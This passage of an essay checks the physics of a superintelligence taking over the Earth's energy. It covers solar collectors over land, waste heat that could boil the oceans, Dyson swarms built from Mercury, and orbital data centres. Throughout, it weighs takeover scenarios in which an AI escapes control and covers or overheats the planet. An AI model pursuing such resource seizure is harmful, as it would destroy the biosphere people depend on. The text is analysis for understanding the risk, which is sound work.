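*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine arguments against economic growth about ten times as fast as today's, including regulation and bottlenecks in production. Binder expects regulation to slow the expansion but doubts that it could stop every country, because countries would compete. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, thinks Binder's analyses show that such an expansion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems right, since a payback time of ten days rules out doubling every five days but is no reason to expect doubling every 16. The estimate of 12 years depends much less on new technology, though it still assumes that robots can do everything and that nobody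 stops them.

The speed would determine how long people had to stop the collectors. The collectors would cover only 6% of the land four doublings before they covered all of it, and most of that 6% could be desert. From that point, people would have almost six years to act at the rate for today's solar farms, but about two months with Binder's film.

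## Would heat make the Earth unusable first?

An industry that ran on petawatts would have to get rid of petawatts of heat. A planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space as infrared light. The hotter it is, the faster it radiates, so extra heat raises the temperature until as much energy leaves as arrives. How far the temperature rises depends on how much energy the machines use and where it comes from.

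### The planet's heat balance

According to the Stefan-Boltzmann law, each square metre of a warm surface radiates σ*T*⁴ watts. Here *T* is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8. The Earth absorbs 122 PW of sunlight, or 240 watts for every square metre of its surface, and to stay in balance it must radiate the same amount:

*T* = (240 / 5.67 × 10^-8)^(1/4) ≈ 255 K

That is −18 °C, but the average at ground level is about 288 K, or 15 °C. The greenhouse effect accounts for the difference. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and other gases absorb most of the infrared light from the ground, so most of the infrared that escapes into space comes from higher, colder air.

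The heat that the Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so 1% more heat raises that temperature by only about a quarter of 1%. If machines added heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, they would release about 1.2 PW, or 60 times the power humanity uses now. The ground would warm by about 0.7 K if it warmed in the same proportion as the planet as a whole.

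Making the Earth darker has the same effect as adding heat. If its albedo fell from 0.30 to 0.25, it would absorb 75% of the incoming light instead of 70%:

288 × ((0.75 / 0.70)^(1/4) − 1) ≈ 5 K

Both results leave out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by a little over 1 K without feedbacks and by about 3 K with them. With feedbacks, the 1.2 PW of extra heat would therefore warm the ground by roughly 2 K.

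### Sunlight that would have arrived anyway

A solar panel uses sunlight that already reaches the Earth. Nearly all the light it absorbs ends up as heat, either in the panel or wherever machines use the electricity. If the ground under the panel would have absorbed just as much light, the panel adds no heat to the planet.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, therefore call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for computing. Fossil fuels and nuclear power, including fusion, release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all their heat adds to what the Earth receives from the sun. Power beamed down from satellites also adds heat if they catch sunlight that would have missed the Earth.

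But solar power is safe in this sense only where the ground is already dark. The table assumes a panel that reflects 10% of the sunlight hitting it and turns 20% of that sunlight into electricity. The last column shows how much heat the Earth gains for each joule of electricity.

| Surface under the panels | Sunlight it reflects | Heat gained per joule of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Open ocean | 6% | −0.2 J |
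| Forest | 12% | 0.1 J |
| Cropland | 20% | 0.5 J |
| Desert sand | 35% | 1.25 J |
| Fresh snow | 80% | 3.5 J |

The reflectivities are typical values, and the changes are slightly too large because the air absorbs some reflected light on its way out. For comparison, a fusion plant that turned 40% of its heat into electricity would add 2.5 joules of heat for every joule of electricity it delivered.

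So the deserts, where covering the ground would do the least harm to living things, are among the worst places for heat. Panels on all of them could supply about 2 PW, but would make the Earth absorb up to 2.5 PW more sunlight. That would warm it by about 1.5 K before feedbacks and perhaps 3 or 4 K after them. Forests would heat up too, even if a superintelligence left them all standing. It could reduce the warming by using panels that reflected the infrared light they couldn't use, or by whitening other ground.

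Fusion would cause much more warming. Delivering 6 PW of electricity, as much as Binder's panels could produce if they covered all the land, would release 15 PW of heat and warm the Earth by about 8.5 K before feedbacks. Power from satellites would cause an intermediate amount of warming, because most of the losses in generating it would occur in orbit. If the receivers wasted almost nothing, 6 PW would warm the Earth by about 3.5 K.

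### What climate models find

Several teams have simulated solar farms far larger than any that exist. Hu and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of solar panels on global climate*, modeled panels across the world's deserts and cities, assuming low greenhouse gas emissions and that people would use the electricity mostly in cities. The panels cooled the deserts by sending energy elsewhere, but using the electricity warmed the cities and offset this cooling. Winds and regional rainfall also changed.

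In *Climate model shows large-scale wind and solar farms in the Sahara increase rain and vegetation*, Li and colleagues (2018) simulated covering the Sahara with solar panels that were 15% efficient and generated an average of 79 TW, about four times present human energy use. The simulated desert warmed by about 1.1 K. The hot, dark ground made air rise, which drew in moister air and brought rain. Plants then spread and darkened the ground further. When they added wind farms, the rainfall more than doubled.

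Whether panels warm or cool a desert depends on how much energy the electricity carries away. Sand that reflects 35% of the sunlight keeps 65% as heat. A panel that reflects 10% and exports 20% as electricity keeps 70%, so the desert warms. If the panel exported 30%, it would keep only 60%, and the desert would cool. The planet gains 90% as heat with either panel, because the electricity becomes heat somewhere else.

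Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover*, used a model that also simulated the ocean. In the simulations, covering a fifth of the Sahara with panels warmed the desert by 1.5 K and the whole world by 0.16 K. Covering half of it warmed the desert by 2.5 K and the world by 0.39 K. The Arctic lost sea ice, and shifts in rainfall caused droughts that damaged the Amazon forest.

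These results fit the simple heat balance. A fifth of the Sahara is about 1.8 million square kilometres, and if each square metre absorbed another 50 watts, the Earth would gain 90 TW and warm by about 0.05 K before feedbacks. Lu and colleagues found about three times as much warming, which is roughly what the total should be with feedbacks included. But the heat balance could not have predicted the drought in the Amazon. The whole Sahara is only about 6% of the world's land, so a much larger project might disrupt rainfall in ways these simulations don't show.

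### Growth until the seas boil

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, treats heat as the main limit on a machine economy. In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he imagined machines collecting 5 or 10% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, or at least a million watts per person. The summary accompanying *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* calls waste heat the physical limit that would be hardest to engineer around, and predicts that it would eventually push industry off the planet.

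According to the same summary, the Earth would become uninhabitable if the economy generated more heat than the planet radiates into space. Trouble would start well below that level, because new heat equal to a tenth of what the Earth radiates would warm it by about 7 K before feedbacks. But Shulman's 5 or 10% would add hardly any heat if the energy came from panels over dark ground.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when growing energy use would reach this and other limits. They start from total human energy use, *D*, which is 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), or about 20 TW. If use grows continuously at a rate *r*, it reaches a limit *H* after

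*t* = ln(*H*/*D*) / *r*

Because of the logarithm, even an enormous increase in the limit buys little time. At a growth rate of 15% a year, making the limit a thousand times higher delays it by only 46 years. Their results give the following times, in years:

| Limit | 1% growth a year | 3% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals all the sunlight reaching the Earth | 910 | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100 °C | 1,000 | 333 | 67 |
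| Deuterium in the oceans runs out | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |
| New stars come within reach too slowly, even at the speed of light | 4,360 | 1,340 | 237 |

The 15% is the rate at which, by their figures, AI's power demand has grown over the past five years. If all energy use grew that fast, the Earth would reach the boiling point of water within a human lifetime. Nachtrieb and Smith call this the Kelvin limit, and calculate the heat it takes from the same balance as before:

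*H* = 122 PW × ((373 / *T*₀)⁴ − 1)

Their result requires a starting temperature, *T*₀, of 255 K, which is the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, but their target of 373 K is for the ground. Correcting this mistake by starting from the ground's 288 K reduces the heat needed from about 440 PW to 220 PW, and the time to reach the limit from 67 years to 62.

Applying AI's growth rate to all energy use makes a larger difference. AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 1.5 exajoules. In a separate simulation, Nachtrieb and Smith let AI's demand grow by 15% a year and all other demand by 2%. With those rates and the corrected starting temperature, boiling would take about 102 years. The original calculation starts with over 400 times too much demand growing at 15% a year, but at that rate the excess shortens the time by only 40 years.

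They also count every joule as new heat, although they explain that only sources such as fusion and fossil fuels add to the heat the Sun supplies. At 15% growth, energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth about six years before the boiling date, so by that date most of the heat would have to come from fusion or from space. In their simulation, solar panels cover the Earth's land around 2100 and fusion uses up the deuterium by 2200. The simulation leaves out the climate, so the economy in it keeps growing for about 70 years after its heat would have boiled the seas.

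*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, objects that people could not survive anywhere near 100 °C, so 67 years is an upper bound. At Nachtrieb and Smith's growth rate for all energy, the ground would warm by 10 K after 45 years, even without feedbacks. Their figures start from all human energy use, including factories and construction, so they do count the energy needed to build data centres, although the post suggests otherwise.

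Boiling the oceans may also take much less heat than 220 PW. As the oceans warm, the air fills with water vapour, and beyond some point the atmosphere can't radiate heat any faster, however hot the ground becomes. In simple models this limit is about 280 watts per square metre, only 40 more than the Earth radiates now. About 20 PW of new heat, a thousand times present human energy use, could therefore start a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans keep evaporating. The real threshold is probably higher, because dry air over the subtropics lets more heat escape than in the simple models.

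The weakest assumption is that 15% growth would last for 67 years, which would multiply energy use by more than 20,000. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI before then, including higher electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human text to train on. World energy use has grown by about 2.1% a year since 1964, and at that rate boiling would be more than 400 years away. But an economy run by robots could grow faster than 15% a year. Binder estimates a doubling time of 17 months for today's solar technology. If energy use grew that fast and fusion supplied it, boiling would take about 19 years.

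Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would gain from the paper's conclusion, and the paper describes collecting solar power in space as the obvious next step. This doesn't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can check.

Other estimates place the danger at a lower temperature. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) sets thresholds at rises of 2% and 15% in absolute temperature, or about 6 K and 43 K at ground level, which would take about 10 PW and 91 PW of new heat. It finds that large warming could come within about 1,000 years. It also cites a finding that warming of more than 10 K would put many species under heat stress, and notes that ecosystems might fail earlier because species depend on each other.

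The economist Wim Naudé (2026) estimates in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* that heat will end economic growth much sooner, in less than 400 years, or about 26 years after someone invents a superintelligence. Reaching 10 PW in 26 years would require energy use to double about every three years. This growth is slower than any of Binder's estimates for an automated economy, so the date is plausible if the growth happens at all and most of the energy comes from sources that add new heat.

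### A countdown of six and a half years

Zhu and Zhu give a far shorter deadline in their sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), warning that heat will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. They set the threshold at 1.5 °C of warming since preindustrial times and assume that the world is 0.3 °C below it. By their figures, warming the Earth by 1 °C takes about 4.76 × 10^23 joules, so the remaining margin is 1.42 × 10^23 joules. The Earth now absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, which adds up to 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year. Dividing the margin by this gives 6.5 years.

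AI's heat adds almost nothing to that number. The Earth is gaining heat mainly because greenhouse gases slow its escape, and Zhu and Zhu call the heat from AI "currently a minor factor". Data centres use about 47 GW, which is 0.0001 watts per square metre, or about 1/15,000 of the present imbalance. All human energy use comes to only about 0.04 watts per square metre.

In one of the paper's scenarios, rapid growth in AI shortens the countdown to four or five years. To shorten it to five, AI would have to add an average of about 200 TW over those years, ten times as much as humanity uses for everything. No data centre plans come close to that. The 1.5 °C threshold is also doubtful, since it is a target governments agreed on, and scientists don't know of a sudden collapse at exactly that temperature.

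But their figure for the Earth's heat capacity implies that adding 1.2 PW would warm the Earth by only about 0.08 K in the first year, because the oceans take up so much heat. Even 15 PW from fusion would take about a year to warm it by 1 K. If collectors could really spread over the land in four and a half months, as in Binder's fastest case, they would finish before the Earth warmed enough to stop them.

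### Boiling the oceans on purpose

In chapter 9 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which a superintelligence boils the oceans to cool its machines. On the book's website, under *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the story their best guess about what is physically possible. They say that the exact technologies are speculative and that it doesn't matter how close a superintelligence gets to the limits of physics. They refer readers to Freitas's paper on ecophagy for the oceans, but give no figure for the power involved.

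Boiling the oceans would take about 3.7 × 10^27 joules. They contain about 1.4 × 10^21 kilograms of water at an average of about 4 °C. Heating a kilogram of it to 100 °C takes about 0.4 MJ, and turning it into steam takes another 2.3 MJ. The estimate is approximate because the steam would build up to about 270 times the present air pressure, and water under such pressure doesn't boil at 100 °C.

All the sunlight that the Earth absorbs would take almost a thousand years to boil the oceans, even if no heat escaped. Boiling them in a century would take about 1,200 PW, ten times the absorbed sunlight, and boiling them in a year would take about 120,000 PW. Solar panels on the ground could never supply that much power. Fusion could, because by Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate the deuterium in the sea holds about 4,000 times the energy needed to boil it.

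The oceans could absorb a lot of heat by boiling, but only once. The steam would carry the heat into the air, where it would stay until the planet radiated it away. A system that meant to stay on Earth for centuries would be limited by how fast the planet could radiate heat, with or without oceans. Boiling the oceans would make sense mainly for a system that wanted an enormous burst of power and did not need the Earth afterwards, for example to launch as many spacecraft as possible before a rival did.

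Long before then, the heat would limit what machines could do on the surface. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), Freitas used the planet's energy balance to calculate a limit on the total mass of nanorobots that could operate at once. A superintelligence could exceed such a limit if it didn't mind the climate changing, so it matters how much heat the machines themselves could tolerate.

### Would machines keep the Earth cool?

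James Lovelock, the scientist whose Gaia theory holds that living things help keep the Earth habitable, argued in *Novacene* (2019) that intelligent machines would protect the climate for their own sake. In an excerpt, Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he predicts that machines will design their own successors and think far faster than humans. He believes they will not need to fight us, because "initially at least" they will depend on organic life to cool the planet.

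Life cools the Earth by removing carbon dioxide from the air. Plants take it up, and tiny sea creatures lock some of it away in shells that become chalk and limestone. In *Gaia's Fever*, another excerpt from the book, Lovelock argues that without this cooling the Earth would be a hot, dead planet like Venus. He puts the limit for any life on an ocean planet at an average of 47 °C, and thinks "even silicon-based intelligence" could not survive beyond it. Above that temperature, he expects water vapour to cause runaway warming, until the air at the surface becomes steam so hot and dense that it dissolves rock.

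Lovelock is right that machines and living things would share an interest in avoiding this. But 47 °C is not a precise threshold. He also suggests that runaway warming would begin once the ocean surface reached the 40s, and that an average of 30 °C might be a tipping point, before admitting that nobody knows. He recommends nuclear power because it emits no carbon dioxide. That makes sense at today's scale, but at tens of petawatts the heat from reactors could cause the warming he feared.

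Lovelock's argument for keeping living things is weaker. Forests and plankton remove carbon dioxide slowly, and a superintelligence with petawatts of power could remove it with machines or put reflectors in the sky. According to The Economist's review, *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, he also expected the machines to cool the Earth by other means. Once those methods worked, the machines would no longer need life for cooling, which may be why he wrote "initially".

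The machines could also tolerate more heat than the biosphere. Manufacturers commonly rate industrial chips for up to 85 °C, and some chips for cars for up to 125 °C. Researchers have run simple silicon carbide circuits at around 500 °C. Ordinary chips generate their own heat, so they need air or water well below their limits to cool them. An outdoor temperature of 40 °C would make cooling harder but wouldn't stop them from working.

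Warmth would make the machines slightly less efficient. A solar panel typically loses 0.3 or 0.4% of its output for each degree of warming, so if the Earth warmed by 15 K, to an average of 30 °C, panels would produce about 5% less. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit would also rise by about 5%. But that much warming would allow a superintelligence to release roughly 10 PW of new heat, 500 times the power humanity uses now. If it cared only about its own output, the extra energy would outweigh the lost efficiency, provided it stayed safely below runaway warming.

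Few ecosystems would survive the same change. Lovelock describes a period about 55 million years ago when the Earth was about 5 °C warmer than now and crocodiles lived in what are now polar seas. A rise of 15 K would be three times as large, and much faster if industry caused it. Many places in the tropics would become too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. Warm surface water also mixes poorly with the nutrient-rich water below. Lovelock points out that this already leaves the sea nearly barren in many warm regions.

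Even a superintelligence that kept the Earth at exactly 15 °C might leave nothing alive. The average temperature depends on the total heat, whatever its source. If orbiting collectors blocked all the sunlight and machines on the ground released 122 PW instead, the planet would still radiate 240 watts per square metre. Solar panels over all the land and sea would warm the Earth by only a degree or two before feedbacks, because most of the surface is already nearly as dark as a panel. Reflectors could cancel that warming, but every plant under the panels would get no sunlight.

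## Why not collect sunlight in space instead?

The obvious objection is that a superintelligence that wanted energy would leave the Earth to collect it. For every joule of sunlight that reaches the Earth, more than two billion joules miss it. A collector in space has no nights, clouds or winters, and its heat need not warm the Earth's air. It also takes up no land, so nobody has to clear a forest or buy out a farmer.

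Soares answers a version of this objection in *But why would the AI kill us*. He argues that a system can harvest both the Sun and the Earth, so a source is worth using if it holds more energy than it takes to extract. He was writing about living matter, but solar panels on the ground easily meet the same condition. That still leaves open whether panels would go on the ground or in space first. An industry that can make only so many panels a month will put them where they help most, which depends on how hard it is to leave the planet.

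### The energy it takes to leave

Lifting one kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least

*GM*/*R* = (3.99 × 10^14) / (6.37 × 10^6) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 joules, or 63 MJ

where *G* is the gravitational constant and *M* and *R* are the Earth's mass and radius. A collector that generates 100 watts per kilogram would return this in about a week.

Present satellites do worse than that. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google's idea for data centres in orbit. Its cost figures imply that SpaceX's Starlink v2 internet satellites produce about 50 watts per kilogram, if each lasts five years. At that rate, a satellite would take two weeks to generate the energy needed to lift it.

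Rockets also waste most of their energy. A large methane rocket such as SpaceX's Starship burns roughly 50 kilograms of propellant for each kilogram it carries to low orbit, and each kilogram of propellant releases about 11 MJ, for a total of about 550 MJ per kilogram of cargo. A collector generating 100 watts per kilogram would produce that much energy in about two months. If the industry had to make the methane with electricity, recovering the energy used would take closer to four months.

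Even so, the energy needed to reach space gives a builder little reason to stay on Earth. Binder's solar film weighs 100 grams per square metre and averages 40 watts on the ground, where it takes 28 hours to generate as much energy as was used to make it. In constant sunlight above the atmosphere, the same film would generate about 340 watts. Launching it by rocket takes 550 MJ per kilogram, and the film would generate as much energy as was used to make and launch it in two days. With a perfectly efficient launcher, this would take under nine hours, even if the film were sent fast enough to escape the Earth. A plastic film would not last long in orbit and would need a frame to hold it flat, but it would generate enough energy to allow for a lot of extra weight.

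### What holds industry on the ground

The mines, smelters and factories are all on Earth. A panel in orbit can power a computer beside it, but it can't run a steelworks unless somebody beams the power down. Until machines can mine and manufacture in space, the electricity for making more panels is needed on the ground.

Launch capacity is a tighter limit. Collecting 6 PW in space, as much as Binder's panels could supply from all the land, would take 60 billion tonnes of collectors at 100 watts per kilogram. Launching them 100 tonnes at a time would take 600 million flights, or one every second for 19 years. The rockets would burn about 650 billion tonnes of methane, more than two centuries of the world's present gas production. For comparison, *Green light for Starmind* (Wall, 2026) counts about 28,000 satellites launched since 1957.

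The best orbits would also fill up. A satellite that circles the Earth above the line between day and night sees the Sun almost all the time. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that low orbits of this kind could hold terawatts of computing. Sunlight collected on land could supply petawatts, or thousands of terawatts.

So an industry that doubled every few months would outgrow what its rockets could carry, and would keep covering the ground in the meantime. But it could use those rockets to send machines to a place with weaker gravity, where they could build more machines.

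The Moon is the nearest such place. Escaping it takes 2.8 MJ per kilogram, less than a twentieth of what escaping the Earth takes, and it has no air to slow a launch. In June 2026, as Business Today reported, Elon Musk wrote that harnessing a millionth of the Sun's power for AI would give "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity". When a commentator asked whether collectors in Earth orbit would be enough, Musk said, without giving a date, that it would take solar panels and radiators made on the Moon, and a mass driver (an electromagnetic launcher) to throw them into deep space.

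A millionth of the Sun's output is 3.8 × 10^20 watts, over 2,000 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At 20 watts each, it could power 2.4 billion times as many brains as there are people. If we measure intelligence by the amount of computing, Musk's comparison would hold even with computers a thousand times less efficient than brains. The collectors would weigh about four million billion tonnes, as much as a layer more than 30 metres deep from the Moon's whole surface. At that scale, building in space would be easier than building on Earth, even for a builder with no interest in sparing the planet.

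### Taking Mercury apart

The most detailed proposal, in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), is to build a Dyson swarm from the whole of Mercury, which is close to the Sun and about 70% metal. They wanted to know how much effort it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach, and found that the swarm could power the launches in six hours or less if each probe delivered a 30-gram machine that could copy itself.

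Machines would dig up the planet, throw the material into space and make it into collectors, which would then power more digging. The calculation rests on five assumptions:

- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as usable power.
- The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface.
- A tenth of the power goes into launching material, at 9 MJ per kilogram. The rest goes into processing it or is lost.
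- Turning material into collectors and putting them in the right orbit takes five years.
- Half of the planet is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions, Mercury would be fully dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years. One square kilometre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight and delivers 3 gigawatts of power. A tenth of that power launches 33 kilograms of material a second, or 5.3 million tonnes in five years. If half the material is usable and collectors weigh 3.9 kilograms per square metre, that is enough for about 670 more square kilometres. Multiplying the collector area by 670 six times would be enough to surround the Sun.

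On these figures, a collector takes under three days to gather as much energy as went into it, so processing accounts for nearly all the time. If processing takes five years, the last collector would be in place after about 39 years, by the delay formula from Binder's model. The job would take about 11 years if processing took one year, and about 70 if it took ten. The five years is a cautious guess by Armstrong and Sandberg, and no one has any evidence for it. They also assume that machines can do any task that humans can, and can build the factories to do it at any scale. The calculation leaves out the weight of the factories.

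Armstrong and Sandberg mention several other difficulties. The collectors would get in each other's way as their number grew, the deeper rock would contain more iron, and it isn't clear how to cool the core while digging it up.

Heat looks like the worst of these. Lifting all of Mercury out of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules. Spread over the last four years of the work, that averages 190 million watts per square metre of the planet's surface, three times what the Sun's surface emits. Mirrors can't light anything more brightly than the Sun's surface, so the power would have to arrive in another form, such as microwaves. If a tenth of it turned to heat at the launchers, the ground would have to reach about 4,000 °C to radiate it away. The departing rock might be able to carry off the heat instead, if it left about 500 °C hotter than it started, but the launchers would then have to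 handle red-hot rock.

Slowing the last stage to a century or two would fix much of this, and the delay would hardly matter to a system with billions of years ahead of it. The project could also start small, since the first square kilometre of collectors would weigh only about 4,000 tonnes. Sending a thousand times that mass would finish the project about seven years sooner, and lifting it to low orbit would take about as much energy as humans now use in 30 hours. So a superintelligence that planned to collect sunlight in space would want a good deal of industry on Earth, but it wouldn't need to cover the Earth to get started.

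A superintelligence might still cover the Earth to get more power in the early years. For roughly the first half of Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable, the swarm would deliver less power than panels on all the Earth's land could. Those panels could be in place in about 15 years with something like today's technology, or in months with Binder's film. A system willing to wait could skip them, but one with a rival or an immediate use for the power would have reason to build both on Earth and in space.

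### Dark, frozen or overheated

A finished swarm would change the Earth even if no machine landed on it. Soares writes that the biosphere "will freeze over" once an AI wraps the Sun in a Dyson sphere. Whether it would freeze depends on where the swarm is and what it does with the energy.

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance that used everything it caught for computing would release all that energy as heat. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that the outer temperature of such a shell depends only on the star's output and the shell's radius. At Mercury's distance, it would be about 630 K (360 °C). The Sun's full power would still flow outward past the Earth, but as infrared.

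Plants can't use infrared. A shell at 630 K would give the Earth less visible light than the stars do, so photosynthesis would stop on land and at sea. Some microbes that live on chemicals in rock would survive, but little else would. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the swarm would go from blocking 1% of the Sun's light to blocking nearly all of it in about five years.

The Earth would not necessarily be cold. Clouds, snow and sand reflect much of the sunlight that reaches them but absorb most infrared, so the planet might absorb nearly all of the 340 watts per square metre that arrive, instead of the 240 it absorbs now. The ground's temperature would depend on how far the infrared penetrated the air. The table gives rough limits, ignoring feedbacks. The lower temperature assumes that the air absorbs the infrared high up, leaving no greenhouse warming at the ground, and the higher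 one assumes that the greenhouse effect works as it does now.

| Share of the energy stored or sent away | Infrared reaching the Earth (W/m²) | Average ground temperature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 340 | 5 to 41 °C |
| A quarter | 255 | −14 to 19 °C |
| Half | 170 | −39 to −9 °C |
| Nine tenths | 34 | −117 to −96 °C |

So for the Earth to freeze as Soares describes, the swarm would have to store or export a large part of its energy, for example as antimatter fuel or as the motion of departing probes. Solar cells couldn't easily do that. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) models a complete sphere of them. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the sphere would run at about 400 K and convert at most 25% of the light, according to pv magazine, so at least three quarters would still leave as heat. Freezing the Earth would require a more efficient kind of collector or taking the Sun apart.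 Soares is right that the biosphere would die under a complete inner swarm, but in most versions it would die from darkness rather than freezing.

Computers might work better farther from the Sun, since most chips fail well below 400 K. A complete swarm running at 27 °C would have to be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The Earth would then be inside the swarm and keep its sunlight, but it would be in danger from heat, because the inner face of the shell would shine infrared on it from every direction. A black shell 2.13 times as far out as the Earth would add about 300 watts per square metre, more than the Earth now absorbs from the Sun, and warm the ground by some 65 K before feedbacks.

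Peters's result for a complete sphere is worse, with warming of 140 K according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. pv magazine nevertheless reports that he concluded a sphere beyond the Earth's orbit would not endanger life. In his abstract, he is more careful, writing that only such a sphere could let life persist and that the Earth would still need some system to control its temperature.

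His compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, covering 22% of the sphere. He estimates that it would turn 4% of the Sun's output into electricity, or 1.56 × 10^25 watts, and warm the Earth by less than 3 K. That is about 800 billion times the power humanity uses now, and far more than any industry on the ground could reach. Plants would still get sunlight.

The swarm would need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Mercury doesn't hold that much, but Venus holds several times the amount needed. A builder would choose this design only if it wanted to keep the Earth habitable, because collectors nearer the Sun catch the same light with far less material.

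Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that the by-products of rapid industrialization are a much more important and more plausible danger to the Earth's climate than a Dyson sphere. The timing supports his view, because industry on the ground could overheat the planet within years, while a Dyson swarm would probably need decades to dim the Sun.

### Data centres in orbit

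People have started to put AI chips in space on a very small scale. Google's Project Suncatcher would fly 81 satellites in a cluster two kilometres across, 650 kilometres up, with lasers carrying data between them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that a panel in a suitable orbit can receive up to eight times as much solar energy a year as one on the ground at mid-latitudes.

The researchers also fired protons at Google's AI chips to simulate radiation in orbit. The memory began to malfunction at nearly three times the dose expected over five years, and no chip failed permanently. Radiation would corrupt about one answer in three million without being detected. They consider that error rate acceptable for answering questions, but don't yet know how it would affect training a model.

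Cost is a bigger obstacle. Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts current launch prices at $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram. Google's team thinks they could fall to $200 by about 2035 if Starship flies around 180 times a year. At that price, getting a kilowatt of solar power into orbit would cost $810 to $7,500 for each year of a satellite's life. Data centres in the United States pay $570 to $3,000 a year for a kilowatt of electricity.

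Google launched its first prototype on 1 October 2026, with four chips and about one kilowatt of solar power. Techno-Science's *Google sent its AI chips into orbit* (2026) reported that the satellite was working but that Google had not yet published results on the chips' performance. Two more satellites should follow in 2027 to test the lasers.

SpaceX's plans are much larger. In January 2026 it applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to launch up to a million satellites. According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX called the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". It also asked the FCC to waive the usual deployment deadlines.

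The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026, over objections from Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) lists collisions and failed disposal among the concerns. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that SpaceX must have its first satellite working by November 2033. The company hopes to be much quicker, though its dates vary. Wall gives the third quarter of 2027, while CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* quotes "as early as 2028" from a share-offering document.

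The first design has a computing payload of 120 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk’s 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*. A million such satellites would use 120 gigawatts, about two and a half times what data centres use now, but only 0.6% of human energy use. That is about one part in three million billion of the Sun's output, so it would be only a small first step towards Kardashev's Type II.

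### Can computers stay cool in a vacuum?

The usual doubt about these plans is cooling. A satellite has to radiate away all its heat because space, though cold, has no air or water to carry it off. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) treats this as a limit that better operations can't remove. A radiator sheds heat faster the hotter it gets, but it can't run hotter than the chips it cools.

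SpaceX's cooling numbers look workable. New Atlas reports that each satellite has 110 square metres of double-sided radiator. At 50 °C, a good radiator sheds about 550 watts per square metre from each face, or 120 kilowatts in all, which matches the computing payload's power use. The solar array can produce up to 250 kilowatts, and if all of that went through the radiators, they would have to run at about 113 °C. Sunlight and heat from the Earth would make cooling somewhat harder.

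Cooling is easier if the chips are spread out. A solar panel in space already has to get rid of nearly all the sunlight it absorbs, and with both faces radiating it settles at around 60 °C. Running chips on the panel's electricity doesn't add to the total heat. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes combining solar cells, chips and radiator in a single panel. Cooling therefore limits how tightly one can pack computers in orbit, but not how much computing the sunlight can support.

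A business putting data centres in orbit has to solve more than cooling. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) concludes that they are technically feasible but can't replace data centres on the ground unless their weight, communications and lifetime are all adequate. A superintelligence would care less about matching the price of a data centre on the ground than about how quickly it could add computing.

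A superintelligence also might not share the companies' reasons for going to space, which are to escape electricity shortages and disputes over land. CBS News reports that American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the 2026 midterm elections. An AI system that had to obey the law would face the same opposition, and cheap launches would make it easier to build in space instead, but a system that had taken control would face no planning disputes.

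The satellites would also add to industry on the ground before they replaced any of it. Factories on Earth would make them all, and if they last about five years, as Wall says Starlink's satellites do, keeping a million in orbit would take 200,000 new ones a year.

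## Would it spare the Earth if that cost almost nothing?

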